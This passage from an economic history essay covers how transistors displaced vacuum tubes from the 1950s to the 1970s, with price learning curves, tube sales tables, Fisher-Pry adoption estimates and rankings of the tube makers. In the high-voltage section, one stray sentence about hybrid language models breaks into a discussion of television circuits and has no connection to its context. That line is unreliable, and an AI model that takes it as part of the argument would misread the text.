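| 1960 | 119.1 | $1.70 | 202 | 8.8 | $11.27 | 99 |
| 1961 | 177.9 | $1.14 | 203 | 13.0 | $7.48 | 97 |
| 1962 | 213.7 | $0.82 | 175 | 26.6 | $4.39 | 117 |
| 1963 | 249.4 | $0.69 | 172 | 50.6 | $2.65 | 134 |
| 1964 | 288.8 | $0.57 | 165 | 118.1 | $1.46 | 172 |
| 1965 | 333.6 | $0.50 | 167 | 274.5 | $0.86 | 236 |

The learning rate is the percentage by which price falls each time cumulative output doubles. If cumulative output doubles d times while the price goes from P₀ to P₁, the learning rate is

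1 − (P₁/P₀)^(1/d)

Counting from 1957, cumulative output of germanium transistors grew from 27.7 million to 1,533 million, or 5.8 doublings, while the price fell to 27% of its starting level. The learning rate, which is the percentage drop in price with each doubling, was therefore about 20%, since 0.27^(1/5.8) is about 0.80. Silicon output grew from 1 million to about 500 million, or 9 doublings, while the price fell to 4.8% of its starting level, so the learning rate was about 29%.

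These rates fit other estimates for the period. Mowery cites the economist John Tilton's finding that production costs for early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30% per doubling. BCG, the consulting firm that popularised the "experience curve", traces the idea to its 1966 cost study for a semiconductor manufacturer. StrategyU's *The experience curve* quotes the firm's founder, Bruce Henderson, as saying that semiconductor prices fell by about 25% per doubling after adjusting for inflation. Prices can fall even if costs don't, though, because competition can squeeze profits.

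The calculation also uses nominal prices. Consumer prices rose by about 12% over these eight years, so the inflation-adjusted rates would be one or two percentage points higher. It also leaves out transistors made before 1957. If factories had already made 20 million germanium transistors by then, for instance, cumulative output would have doubled only 5 times and the rate would be 23%.

The average silicon transistor sold in 1957 was probably a costly military type, while many of those sold in 1965 were simpler types for civilian equipment. In *Anteing Up*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Slomovic (1988) reports that the military paid about twice as much per device as private customers in the middle and late 1950s. Other estimates put the ratio at four. Even if the military had bought all silicon transistors in 1957, at four times the civilian price, and none in 1965, that shift alone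 would have cut the average price only to a quarter of its 1957 level, whereas it actually fell to about a twentieth.

The biggest problem is that the rate was not steady. Between 1957 and 1960, prices fell by less than 3% per doubling for germanium and about 11% for silicon. Between 1960 and 1965, the rates were about 39% and 41%. Extending the 1957 to 1960 germanium trend would have given a 1965 price of about $1.59, more than three times the actual price.

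The planar process probably doesn't explain the whole change. Fairchild began selling planar transistors just as it happened, but germanium prices turned at the same time, and few germanium transistors were planar. Growing competition between manufacturers probably explains part of the fall in both silicon and germanium prices, and a shift toward cheaper types may explain some of it too. Average prices don't show how much of the fall came from these causes and how much came from factories learning to make transistors more efficiently.

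### How silicon overtook germanium

Germanium transistors replaced tubes in the first markets, but within a decade silicon transistors were replacing germanium ones. In 1964 silicon transistors brought in $172 million and germanium ones $165 million, although factories still made more than twice as many germanium transistors. Slomovic says silicon overtook germanium in 1966, but doesn't specify whether in units or dollars. The date fits units, since silicon output more than doubled in 1965, to 82% of germanium's.

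Early silicon transistors tolerated heat better and leaked less current than germanium ones, but germanium was easier to work with and faster. Low leakage mattered in computers because a transistor representing a zero or a one has to pass almost no current when it is off. Seymour Cray, who designed computers at Control Data, needed a transistor that switched in less than 3 nanoseconds and could survive among hundreds of thousands of others in a hot cabinet. He gave Fairchild $500,000 to develop one. Hoerni did so by adding traces of gold and using epitaxy, the growth of a thin extra layer of crystal on the wafer. In July 1961 it became the first silicon transistor to be faster than germanium ones. Control Data's 6600 computer used 600,000 transistors, and in 1964 the company ordered more than 10 million devices from Fairchild, equivalent to about a twelfth of that year's American output of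 silicon transistors.

Germanium's last advantage over silicon was its lower cost, and silicon's oxide was decisive in ending it. Silicon heated in oxygen or steam grows a hard, insulating layer that sticks to the surface, blocks chosen impurities, protects the junctions and supports the metal connections. Germanium's oxide can't do these jobs because it dissolves in water and breaks down when heated on the crystal. Manufacturers could deposit a different insulator on germanium, and some made planar germanium transistors, but this required an added material, while silicon could form its own insulator. The Computer History Museum considers the oxide the main reason for silicon's dominance in microchips.

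When Texas Instruments began selling silicon transistors in 1954, nobody could have known which property of silicon would matter most in the long run. The first customers bought silicon because it worked in the heat. Its more important advantage was in manufacturing, and that emerged only with Frosch's accident a year later and Hoerni's planar transistor nearly five years after the launch. In 1954, silicon would have seemed a slower and more expensive alternative to germanium, useful for equipment that ran hot.

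The first successful silicon transistor design did not last either. In 1959 John Atalla and Dawon Kahng at Bell Labs made a transistor in which a metal electrode, separated from the silicon by a layer of oxide, controls the current. It was slow, and AT&T had no pressing use for it in the telephone system, so Bell Labs dropped it. Fairchild and RCA took it up. More than 99% of microchips now use this type, known as MOS. Their makers still rely on oxide layers, photographic masks and flat wafers, so skill in the manufacturing process stayed useful for longer than skill in any one kind of transistor.

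### AT&T's licences and lessons

AT&T controlled the basic patents and might have kept competitors out for years, but it let many other firms work on these problems. Bell Labs invited 301 people from industry, the armed forces and universities to a symposium in September 1951. In April 1952 it held a nine-day course on the technology for more than 100 people from nearly 40 companies. The course included practical knowledge that patents leave out, and its published notes became known as "Ma Bell's cookbook".

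*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) reports that AT&T charged $25,000 in advance for a transistor licence and counted it toward later royalties. The royalty was 5% of a transistor's selling price until AT&T cut it to 2% in 1953. At 2%, the advance covered the royalties on the first $1.25 million of sales, so the licence added little to the price of a transistor. More than 30 companies bought a licence.

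AT&T had an obvious reason to be generous. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to break it up, and high charges for the transistor would have drawn attention to its market power. Mowery adds that the armed forces, which were funding some of Bell Labs' transistor work by then, also wanted the technology to spread. They paid for 3,000 copies of the proceedings of the 1951 symposium. Bell's engineers also expected to benefit, since the telephone system could use whatever other firms invented. Some of the evidence for this last motive comes from internal memos written a decade later, when the policy already looked like a success, so hindsight may have influenced it. The lawsuit ended in 1956 with AT&T intact but required to license its existing patents for free.

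The licences brought in firms with no history in tubes and people who later changed the field. Centralab, an electronics company, bought a licence and sent a young engineer, Jack Kilby, to the course. Sony took a licence in 1953, while still struggling to stay in business. By 1959, according to Mowery, new firms such as Texas Instruments, Transitron and Fairchild accounted for 63% of American semiconductor sales.

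To measure the effect on invention, Nagler and colleagues counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's transistor patents. They compared 72 of Bell's patents with other firms' patents from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before 1952. After licensing began, citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135% relative to the comparison group, with an uncertainty range of roughly 60 to 210%. This amounted to only about one extra citation per patent every five years. Young and small companies accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase. Companies that had attended the symposia increased their citations most relative to their size, but most of the additional patents came from companies that had not attended. Citations did not rise further when royalties fell to zero in 1956, which suggests that access mattered more than price.

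The increase might instead reflect an improvement in the transistor itself. Bell Labs announced the junction transistor in July 1951, and inventors might have rushed to it in 1952 whatever the licensing terms. The study includes the caveat that no matched patent is a good stand-in for the transistor. Its strongest evidence against this explanation is a second test, which compares different fields citing the same Bell patents. AT&T still kept competitors out of telephone equipment, so licensing should have had little effect there, while a better transistor should have attracted telephone inventors too. The increase came from other fields. The study can't separate the effect of the licence from that of the teaching that came with it, or show whether the inventions would have come a few years later anyway.

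### Research money and purchases

The American government supported the new industry by paying for research and buying its products. Slomovic's figures add up to $362 million in government purchases of semiconductors between 1955 and 1959. Estimates of the government's share of the industry's research spending differ. Mowery, following Tilton, puts it at nearly a quarter in the late 1950s. *Offshore Production in the International Semiconductor Industry* (Flamm, 1981) cites industry estimates of 44% for 1958 to 1974 and 47% for 1958 to 1969. Those periods include the big missile and space programmes of the 1960s, which may explain some of the gap.

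The armed forces spent part of this money on their own programmes for making electronics smaller, none of which produced the integrated circuit. The Navy's Project Tinkertoy, which cost about $5 million between 1950 and 1953, automated the assembly of small circuits. It worked, but new ways of making transistors had overtaken it by the time it finished. From 1957 to 1963, the Army spent $26 million on the Micromodule, mostly at RCA. The Army and the Navy also paid for work on circuits made of thin films. The Air Force backed "molecular electronics", in which a piece of solid material would perform a circuit's whole function without containing recognisable parts such as transistors and resistors.

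Kilby developed his integrated circuit at Texas Instruments without government money, and Fairchild's founders worked out the planar process while trying to sell transistors for bombers and missiles. Both companies knew what the military wanted and how much it would pay. Mowery compares the prospect of large contracts to a prize, because the government described the result it needed and companies risked their own money on finding a way to achieve it. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to develop integrated circuits only after Kilby had shown that one could work.

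Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, however, credits the birth of the integrated circuit partly to wise Defense Department policy. The Air Force was praising its own side, and its favoured research programme had been pursuing a different approach. Still, the claim is reasonable as a description of the department's purchasing. Some military research on miniaturisation also succeeded. The U.S. Army credits its Signal Corps with inventing dip-soldered printed wiring in 1948, which led to the first practical mechanised production lines for electronics in the United States.

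Public funding also helped in ways that a list of inventions leaves out. During the Second World War, the government paid 30 to 40 laboratories to study germanium and silicon for radar, and Bell Labs built on what they learned. By 1953 the Defense Department was funding pilot production lines at five companies. In 1956 the Signal Corps committed $14 million to improving transistor production at twelve companies. Flamm counts another $36 million or so in grants between 1951 and 1959 for factories with far more capacity than the country then needed. The government's results were poor mainly when it chose a design in advance, and much better when it funded basic physics or production of a device that already worked.

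Government purchases made the most difference for the integrated circuit, because private buyers were wary of it. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided against using integrated circuits in its System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. According to Slomovic, the government bought all $4 million worth of integrated circuits sold in 1962 and 85% of the $41 million worth sold in 1964. These orders let manufacturers increase output and cut costs until civilian customers became interested. By 1968 the government was spending nearly 30 times as much on integrated circuits as in 1962, but its share of the market had fallen to 37% because other buyers' spending had grown even faster.

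## Why tubes stayed in use for decades

American factories sold more receiving tubes in 1955 than in any other year from 1950 to 1962. By then the transistor was more than seven years old and had almost replaced tubes in hearing aids.

### Tube sales from 1949 to 1973

The Electronic Industries Association (EIA), the manufacturers' trade body, counted receiving-tube sales every year, and *The Radio Annual* (1964) printed the figures for 1950 to 1962. The totals in the table include exports and sales to the government. The United States Tariff Commission used EIA data to compile the unit figures from 1966 onward for *Electronic Receiving Tubes and Transistors* (1971) and later inquiries.

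| Year | For new equipment (millions) | For repairs (millions) | All sales (millions) | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 301.5 | 69.3 | 383.0 | 250 |
| 1951 | 247.9 | 94.6 | 375.6 | 261 |
| 1952 | 241.4 | 83.8 | 368.5 | 259 |
| 1953 | 293.6 | 112.8 | 437.1 | 304 |
| 1954 | 246.7 | 115.4 | 385.1 | 276 |
| 1955 | 288.8 | 150.7 | 479.8 | 358 |
| 1956 | 263.0 | 166.6 | 464.2 | 374 |
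| 1957 | 240.7 | 184.5 | 456.4 | 384 |
| 1958 | 191.8 | 167.8 | 397.4 | 342 |
| 1959 | 227.7 | 170.7 | 432.9 | 369 |
| 1960 | 200.4 | 161.1 | 393.1 | 332 |
| 1961 | 188.2 | 150.2 | 375.0 | 311 |
| 1962 | 190.1 | 134.4 | 361.2 | 302 |
| 1966 | | | 361.3 | |
| 1967 | | | 270.6 | |
| 1968 | | | 254.2 | |
| 1969 | | | 232.2 | |
| 1970 | | | 184.7 | |
| 1971 | | | 177.4 | |
| 1972 | | | 159.9 | |
| 1973 | | | 133.4 | |

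Tube sales about doubled in 1950, mainly because of television. Don Mitchell, the president of the tube maker Sylvania, had put 1949 sales at about 190 million tubes and expected 200 million in 1950, according to the trade newsletter Television Digest (1949). Factories sold 383 million in 1950. Television Digest put the average television set at 23 tubes, besides its picture tube, and the average radio at 6.

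Sales peaked in units in 1955 and in value in 1957, because the average price rose from 75 to 84 cents in between. (Gernsback's price of 33 cents for 1955 is less than half the EIA average, which presumably includes dearer replacement and military types.)

The decline that followed was slow and uneven. *$15.1-Billion Electronics Market in 1963* (Electronics World, April 1963) said that forecasters had written off the tube industry many times, and estimated that year's sales at $230 million to $270 million. But in 1966 factories shipped as many tubes as in 1962. Television again seems the likely reason, since American producers shipped 11.7 million sets in 1966, whereas the head of one manufacturer had expected the industry to sell 6.7 million in 1963. Tube shipments then fell by about 13% a year. They dropped below half of their 1955 peak only in 1969, and by 1973 they were 72% below it.

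The Tariff Commission's dollar values for the later shipments don't continue the EIA series. They rest on average prices estimated by the Commerce Department, and the Commission valued the same 1970 shipments at $166 million in one report and $200 million in another. Its figure of $444 million for 1966 would exceed the 1957 peak, but it depends on an average price of $1.23 a tube, which supposedly fell to $1.07 a year later. The Commission's vice chairman, Joseph Parker, also dated the peak of American demand to 1966, at 443 million tubes. But his figure included exports, and factories had sold more tubes in the United States alone in 1955, 455 million.

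### When semiconductors overtook tubes

American manufacturers shipped $188.1 million of receiving tubes and $177.2 million of semiconductors in the first half of 1959, according to a Commerce Department survey of 450 firms reported in Television Digest (1959). By 1962, combined sales of transistors ($289 million) and semiconductor rectifiers ($166 million) were more than 50% higher than sales of receiving tubes.

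Semiconductor sales probably passed receiving tube sales around the end of 1959, and by 1960 at the latest. By Langlois and Steinmueller's figures, transistors alone brought in $301 million in 1960, $31 million less than receiving tubes. Sales of diodes and rectifiers, which were well over $100 million a year in 1959, would have more than closed that gap. Factories made about 300 million transistors in 1963 and 407 million in 1964, so transistors probably didn't pass receiving tubes in units until one of those years.

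But receiving tubes were less than half of the tube business. The same survey recorded $87.9 million in television picture tubes and $124.7 million in power and special-purpose tubes. All tubes together therefore outsold semiconductors by more than two to one in 1959.

In that half-year, military equipment still used $122.9 million worth of receiving, power and special-purpose tubes, compared with $74.4 million worth of semiconductors. The armed forces were the transistor's most generous customers, but they still needed tubes for radars and transmitters that no transistor could power, and for maintaining years' worth of older equipment.

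### How fast a single use changed

In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric proposed a simple formula for the way a new technology replaces an old one:

f/(1 − f) = exp(k(t − t₀))

Here f is the new technology's share of a use, t is the date, t₀ is the date when the share reaches one half, and k sets the speed. The left side is the ratio of new to old, which under this formula grows by a constant percentage each year. The share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at the start, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. Growth is plausibly slow early on because few designers know the new device and few factories make it, and slow near the end because only the most difficult jobs are left.

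A common measure of speed is the time the new technology's share takes to rise from 10% to 90%. The ratio of new to old then rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. Since the natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, the change takes about 4.4/k years.

The United States Tariff Commission published estimates of the average number of receiving tubes in each imported colour television, based on data from an American producer. The table starts from 18 tubes per set in 1969.

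| Year | Tubes per set | Share replaced (f) | Ratio of replaced to remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 1970 | 16 | 11% | 0.125 |
| 1971 | 12 | 33% | 0.5 |
| 1972 | 9 | 50% | 1 |
| 1973 | 5 | 72% | 2.6 |

Between 1970 and 1973 the ratio grew from 0.125 to 2.6, a factor of about 21. The natural logarithm of 21 is about 3, so over three years k is about 1 a year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes a little over four years.

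The answer depends heavily on the starting point. An earlier United States Tariff Commission report put the average for 1968 at 20 tubes. From that base, k is about 0.8 and the change takes more than five years. Even the 1968 sets may already have contained some transistors. If a colour set without any would have needed 25 tubes, k drops below 0.6 and the change takes seven and a half years. The averages also don't show how much sets differed. An average of 5 tubes in 1973 could mean that nearly every set had about five, or that most had none and a minority had a dozen or more.

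Black-and-white sets changed more slowly. Imported ones averaged 12 tubes in 1969 and still had 8 in 1973. They cost about $54 each at import in 1973, compared with $187 for a colour set, which presumably left less money for new components and redesign.

### How quick changes add up to a slow one

Transistors replaced most of the tubes in colour televisions in about five years. The whole replacement took more than twenty, mostly because the change began at different times in different uses.

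Suppose four uses of equal size each switch to transistors at the speed just calculated, with a k of 1, and reach their halfway points in 1954, 1959, 1965 and 1972. Each use takes about 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% converted. The four combined take nearly 19 years, passing 10% in mid-1953, when the first use is about 40% converted, and 90% in 1972, when the last is about 60% converted. A single curve fitted to the total would have a k of about 0.23, which would make adoption look very gradual even though engineers switched quickly in each use once the transistor suited it.

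The biggest of the real uses came last. Even within television the dates were far apart. Television Digest (1961) reported in May that Sony would start selling a transistor television in New York the following month. It had an 8½-inch screen and a rechargeable battery, so its buyers, like those of portable radios, were paying for portability. The average imported colour set didn't lose half its tubes until about eleven years later.

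Tube sales can also rise while tubes lose market share, if the market grows fast enough. Imported televisions, colour and black-and-white together, contained 53.9 million tubes in 1969 and 62.4 million in 1972. The number of tubes in each colour set fell by half over those years, but imports of sets rose from 4.0 million to 6.4 million. The total number of tubes did not fall until 1973, when it dropped to 46.9 million.

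Shipments from American factories make the decline in tubes look a little steeper than it was, because they leave out the tubes inside imported televisions. Shipments fell by 43% between 1969 and 1973, while American purchases, which include those tubes, fell by 36%.

### Repairs

Tubes wear out, so every tube set sold created demand for replacements. In 1928, replacements made up two thirds of the 61.6 million tubes that Americans bought, according to the magazine Radio Broadcast. By 1950 the share sold for repairs had fallen to 18%, partly because so many people were buying their first television. It climbed to 40% in 1957 as those sets aged.

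Repair sales postponed the effects of the transistor on the tube business. Between 1955 and 1957, sales of tubes for new equipment fell by 48 million, while sales for repairs rose by 34 million and made up for 70% of the loss. At the end of 1957 Americans owned 46.7 million televisions and 130 million radios. At 23 and 6 tubes each, those sets would have held about 1.9 billion tubes, of which owners replaced roughly a tenth that year. (The count includes broken sets, and some of the radios already had transistors.)

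Demand for replacement tubes disappeared only as people threw away their old sets. Americans scrapped 3 million televisions in 1960, or nearly 6% of those they owned at the start of the year. At a steady 6%, half of the sets built in any year would still be around nearly twelve years later. Most sets in 1960 were less than ten years old and would have been scrapped faster as they aged, so it probably took less time than that for half to be gone. Still, a set built with tubes in 1970 could easily have needed new ones in 1980.

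Tubes' short life was one of their main faults, but it helped keep factories busy making replacements. Transistors created little repair business. In 1961 Sylvania, which made tubes itself, extended its warranty on transistor radios to five years but gave only one year on radios with tubes.

Repair sales began to fall after 1957, while the number of televisions was still growing, and were down 27% by 1962. Better tubes and imported tubes may each explain part of the fall, but the EIA's figures don't separate their effects.

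### High voltages and high frequencies

The Tariff Commission found in its 1974 reports that, apart from repairs, receiving tubes were still used mainly in high-voltage or high-current circuits. Televisions had several of these. To draw a picture, a set swept an electron beam across the screen more than 15,000 times a second, and the same circuit usually generated the voltage that accelerated the beam, about 25,000 volts in a large colour set. Each time the beam flew back to start a new line, the device driving the sweep had to withstand a pulse of a thousand volts or more. Tubes could do this easily, but transistors that could do it reliably at a price television makers would pay weren't available until the late 1960s or later.

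Television tuners were hard to build with transistors because they had to handle much higher frequencies than an ordinary portable radio. American stations broadcast on frequencies from 54 to 216 megahertz, and on much higher ones in the UHF band. Laboratory transistors could reach part of this range by 1954, but set makers needed millions of cheap transistors that produced little noise.

Many television manufacturers started with the tubes that were easiest to replace. They used transistors in the stages that handle weak signals and kept tubes for the sweep and high-voltage circuits, much as designers of car radios had done in the 1950s. The few tubes left in the average colour set of 1973 presumably did mostly high-voltage work. Hybrid language models similarly combine older and newer components.

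Televisions that mixed tubes and transistors gave designers practice with transistors years before an all-transistor set made commercial sense. But they also kept tubes in production, because designers could still use a tube wherever it was better or cheaper.

By the early 1970s tubes were losing their price advantage. The average price of a receiving tube rose from 97 cents in 1969 to $1.14 in 1973, roughly in line with inflation. Between 1968 and 1972 the average transistor fell from 47 to 32 cents and the average integrated circuit from $2.23 to $1.16. Falling volume probably made each tube more expensive to produce. The Commission explained that automatic machinery paid off only in long production runs, and that types made in small numbers were usually cheaper to assemble by hand. One integrated circuit could also do the work of many transistors, which helped end the use of receiving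 tubes in television. Integrated circuits hadn't existed when hearing aids switched from tubes to transistors.

### Proven reliability

Undersea telephone cables are an extreme case of waiting for proof. A long cable needs amplifiers, called repeaters, every few dozen miles, and replacing a failed one may mean sending a ship to haul up cable from several kilometres down. The first transatlantic telephone cable, TAT-1, opened in September 1956 with tube repeaters, and TAT-3 (1963) and TAT-4 (1965) used them too. AT&T first used transistors in a major undersea system in 1968, between Florida and the Virgin Islands, and first used them across the Atlantic in 1970, with TAT-5.

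TAT-1 consisted of two cables, one for each direction, with 51 repeaters apiece and three tubes in each repeater, for a total of 306 tubes. For the engineers to expect no more than one failure in twenty years, the tubes had to fail at an average rate of no more than one per 54 million hours of operation. A transistor running continuously since 1948 would have accumulated about 70,000 hours by 1956. Engineers can test thousands of devices at once to measure how often they fail at random in their first years, but this can't show whether all of them will begin to wear out in year twelve. Bell Labs had tested its conservatively designed cable tubes for many years, and no transistor, however good, could have had such a record in 1956.

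In the buyer's sum, the cost of a failure, f, was enormous and the transistor's average life, L, was unknown. Transistors used less power, which mattered because the current for the repeaters had to travel along the cable from shore, but that advantage couldn't outweigh the uncertainty about L. TAT-1 stayed in service until 1978.

### Systems that outlive their parts

Large systems can keep an old device in use long after designers would stop choosing it for new systems. The US Air Force's SAGE network collected data from radars and directed fighters toward approaching bombers. IBM built its computers, which used about 50,000 tubes per pair. The first centre began operating in 1958. Within two years all new computer designs used transistors, but the last SAGE centres kept running until 1983.

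If the tubes had lasted 100,000 hours on average, as in the earlier example, one in each centre would have failed every two hours. The engineers planned for this by giving each centre two computers, so that one could take over while technicians worked on the other. The technicians also regularly varied the supply voltages to find weak tubes before they failed in service. Once the Air Force had paid for these measures, it could tolerate the tubes' poor reliability.

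Replacing the Air Force's tube computers would have meant rewriting and retesting a very large program that was tied to particular radars, telephone lines and consoles. The Air Force planned underground centres with transistor computers, but the government cancelled them in 1960, when missiles were becoming a bigger threat than bombers. The old machines stayed because nobody wanted to pay for new ones to do a job that was becoming less important.

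### Late tube designs

Tube makers also improved their product. In 1959 RCA introduced the nuvistor, a thimble-sized tube of metal and ceramic that worked well at high frequencies and was used in television tuners and measuring instruments. General Electric followed in 1961 with the Compactron, which put the working parts of several tubes into one glass envelope with a twelve-pin base, saving space, sockets and assembly work. Both designs addressed the tube's disadvantages in size and power and sold for years, but both still needed a heated cathode. The Compactron is another reason for caution with the television figures above, because one Compactron could replace two or three older tubes, lowering a set's tube count without adding any transistors.

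### The tubes that survive

Brian Potter argued in a January 2026 essay for his newsletter Construction Physics that the vacuum tube was a family of devices. Sales of other kinds of tube in that family support his view. In 2004, American manufacturers shipped $637.7 million worth of transmitting, industrial and special-purpose tubes, excluding X-ray tubes, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Value of Shipments of Semiconductors, Printed Circuit Boards, and Other Electronic Components*. The 1993 figure, from an earlier Bureau table, was $677.6 million, so the business was shrinking only slowly.

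Power and special-purpose tubes had sold at a rate of about $250 million a year in 1959. The categories may not match exactly, but sales in dollars apparently more than doubled over the next 45 years. Consumer prices rose about six and a half times over the same period, so real sales fell by roughly 60%. That is a large decline, though nothing like the near disappearance of the receiving tube. (Factories still make a few types of receiving tube, mainly for guitar and hi-fi amplifiers, whose owners like the way they sound.)

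The most familiar vacuum tube still in use is the magnetron. Nearly every microwave oven contains one, which produces about a kilowatt of microwaves at 2.45 gigahertz. Transistors can do this too, and they offer finer control over the heating, but a magnetron does it with one cheap part. An oven also doesn't need a very steady frequency, because small drifts hardly matter for heating food.

Communications satellites use travelling-wave tubes, in which an electron beam runs down the middle of a long wire helix while the signal travels along the wire. Because the signal follows the turns, it moves forward only about as fast as the beam. The signal gathers the electrons into bunches, as in a klystron, but here the bunches give up their energy to it all along the tube. The tube amplifies a wide range of frequencies because it doesn't need a cavity tuned to one of them.

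The best travelling-wave tubes for satellites turn more than 60% of their electrical power into signal, generally well above what transistor amplifiers achieve at the same power and frequency. On a satellite, every wasted watt requires more solar panel to supply it and more radiator to get rid of the heat. Makers of hearing aids and jet fighters switched to transistors in the 1950s to reduce power use and cooling, but on satellites the same needs favour the tube. The tube's reputation for wearing out doesn't count against it much, since designers can run it gently and carry a spare. The two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, were still sending data to Earth through travelling-wave tubes in 2025.

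## What happened to the tube makers

The leading American tube makers were among the first companies to make transistors. Burgess (2009), in a history of Raytheon's semiconductor business, reports that the company had a provisional data sheet for its first transistor by 3 November 1948, about four months after Bell Labs announced the invention. Sylvania had been selling germanium diodes since 1946. General Electric presented its alloy-junction transistor at a conference in June 1951, and RCA then gave up point-contact transistors to work on the new type.

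Tube makers also made some of the early improvements to the transistor. Lake (1976), in *Transnational Activity and Market Entry in the Semiconductor Industry*, lists eight major types of transistor, taken from the economist John Tilton's 1971 study of the industry. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, was first to produce four of them commercially, one at the same time as Texas Instruments. General Electric was first with the alloy-junction transistor in 1952. Philco, which made radios and tubes, was first with the surface-barrier transistor in 1954, which was fast enough for computers. Western Electric, Texas Instruments and Fairchild introduced the three types that came after 1954.

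### More research, fewer sales

By 1959 the established firms, Western Electric and eight tube makers, were doing at least half of the industry's research but making little more than a third of its sales. Langlois and Steinmueller take these figures from Tilton.

| | Government research funds ($ million) | Company research funds ($ million) | Semiconductor sales ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Electric and eight tube makers | 12.7 (78%) | 27.2 (50%) | 149.5 (37%) |
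| Newer firms | 3.5 (22%) | 26.8 (50%) | 252.1 (63%) |

For every dollar of semiconductor sales, the established group spent 18 cents of its own money on research, and the newer firms spent 11 cents. With government money included, the figures are 27 and 12 cents. Western Electric probably accounts for part of this gap, because it had Bell Labs behind it and legal restrictions kept it from selling semiconductors on the open market. The eight tube makers alone may have spent less on research per dollar of sales than these figures imply.

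They were also growing quickly. *The Transistor*, a chapter of an online history of computer communications, puts the whole industry's shipments in 1957 at $151 million. The group's sales in 1959 were about as large. A manager at one of these companies could have seen the transistor business as a success in 1959.

The newer firms did best in the military market, with 69% of sales. The government bought about 45% of all semiconductors that year, so if nearly all of that was military, the newer firms had about 58% of the civilian market and the established group about 42%. TIME's *Transistor Transition* says that RCA, General Electric and Sylvania dominated the market for transistors in consumer goods, which didn't need close tolerances, while smaller companies led in many high-quality types. Consumer transistors were cheap, so the tube makers probably had a much larger share of units sold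 than of revenue.

### Who was still on the list

The consultant Ian Mackintosh ranked the ten largest American "merchant" producers, meaning companies that sold semiconductors to others, at four dates between 1955 and 1975. The table lists every company he ranked in 1955 or 1960, plus Raytheon. A dash means the company was not in the top ten.

| Company | 1955: transistors | 1960: semiconductors | 1965: semiconductors | 1975: integrated circuits |
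|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tube makers** | | | | |
| Philco | 3 | 3 | 8 | – |
| Sylvania | 4 | 10 | – | – |
| General Electric | 6 | 4 | 5 | – |
| RCA | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Westinghouse | 8 | – | – | – |
| Raytheon | – | – | 10 | – |
| **Others** | | | | |
| Hughes | 1 | 9 | – | – |
| Transitron | 2 | 2 | 9 | – |
| Texas Instruments | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Motorola | 9 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Clevite | 10 | 7 | – | – |
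| Fairchild | – | 8 | 3 | 2 |

RCA was the only old American tube maker left in the top ten in 1975. Signetics, in ninth place, belonged to Philips, a Dutch company that had made tubes for decades. Several of the others, such as Intel and National Semiconductor, had not been in the top ten at any of the earlier dates.

The columns rank different products, which makes the decline look neater than it was. General Electric, for instance, was strong in semiconductors for handling large currents. Lake credits it with the first commercial thyristor, a solid-state switch for such currents, in 1956. The company could have sold many thyristors in 1975 and still been missing from a ranking of integrated circuits.

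General Electric is fifth in the 1965 ranking that Langlois and Steinmueller print, although their text says that the big diversified electronics companies had fallen out of the top five by then. Morris's *The growth and decline of the semiconductor industry within the U.K. 1950-1985* (1994) supports the ranking, listing General Electric as fourth in 1963 and fifth in 1966, and RCA as fifth as late as 1972. Raytheon's position is harder to explain. Burgess calls it the world's leading transistor producer in the early 1950s, but Mackintosh leaves it out of the ranking for 1955. Burgess also says that it decided to leave the semiconductor market in 1962, but Mackintosh puts it tenth in 1965, so its withdrawal was evidently incomplete.

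Mackintosh's table lists merchants, so it also leaves out companies that made semiconductors for their own use. The two big ones were IBM and AT&T, which had been among the largest users of tubes and made the change successfully. IBM, which had built its early computers from tubes, designed an automated transistor production line in the late 1950s and shipped it to Texas Instruments, its main supplier. By 1960 IBM had set up its own components division, and by the 1970s it was the world's largest producer of integrated circuits.

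Tube makers were not much more likely to drop off the list than other early leaders. One of the five tube makers ranked in 1955 was still there in 1975, compared with two of the five other companies, and a difference of one company is too small to mean much.

### New firms failed too

Most companies that tried to make semiconductors did badly, whatever their background. TIME counted 81 that had entered since the invention of the transistor. Of these, 50 had given up or were "slipping fast", and only a dozen or so were vigorous competitors. The article appears to date from 1958, because it reports one company's 1957 sales but forecasts the next year's, and its estimate of $195 million for the whole industry "this year" is close to the $210 million later recorded for 1958.

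If the 81 included Tilton's eight tube makers, the other 73 were newcomers. In 1960 four of the eight tube makers were in Mackintosh's top ten, compared with six of the 73 newcomers, or about 8%. A tube maker therefore had a much better chance than a typical newcomer, and newcomers did better as a group partly because there were so many of them. The size of that advantage depends on who counts as an entrant. Morris records only 23 companies entering between 1951 and 1958. If eight of those were tube makers, six of the other 15 reached the top ten, which is 40% and not far from the tube makers' half. TIME presumably counted many small firms that Morris's source left out.

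Herman Fialkov, the founder of General Transistor, one of the companies TIME admired, agreed that a shakeout was coming and expected to survive it. According to the engineering magazine EEJournal, General Instrument shut General Transistor down in 1960. Transitron, second only to Texas Instruments in 1960, had dropped to ninth by 1965 and was off the list ten years later. The United States Tariff Commission's *Transistors and Diodes* (1973) reports that the number of American transistor or diode makers with shipments of at least $100,000 fell from about 35 in 1967 to about 25 in 1971.

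In Morris's figures, 71 of the 91 companies that entered between 1951 and 1977 did so in three periods: 1952–53, 1959–63 and 1968–72. He links these periods to changes in manufacturing technology, when newcomers had less catching up to do. Established producers had to get through each change while facing new competitors. Two of the periods fell between Mackintosh's first ranking and his last. Three of the ten companies on the first list were also on the last, which is what one would expect if a leading company had about a 55% chance of staying on the list through each change (0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.3). Most of the early leaders could therefore have dropped off the list over twenty years even if tube makers had no special weakness.

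Still, the established companies started with money, customers and large laboratories, and one might have expected them to do better than average.

### Did the transistor destroy their skills?

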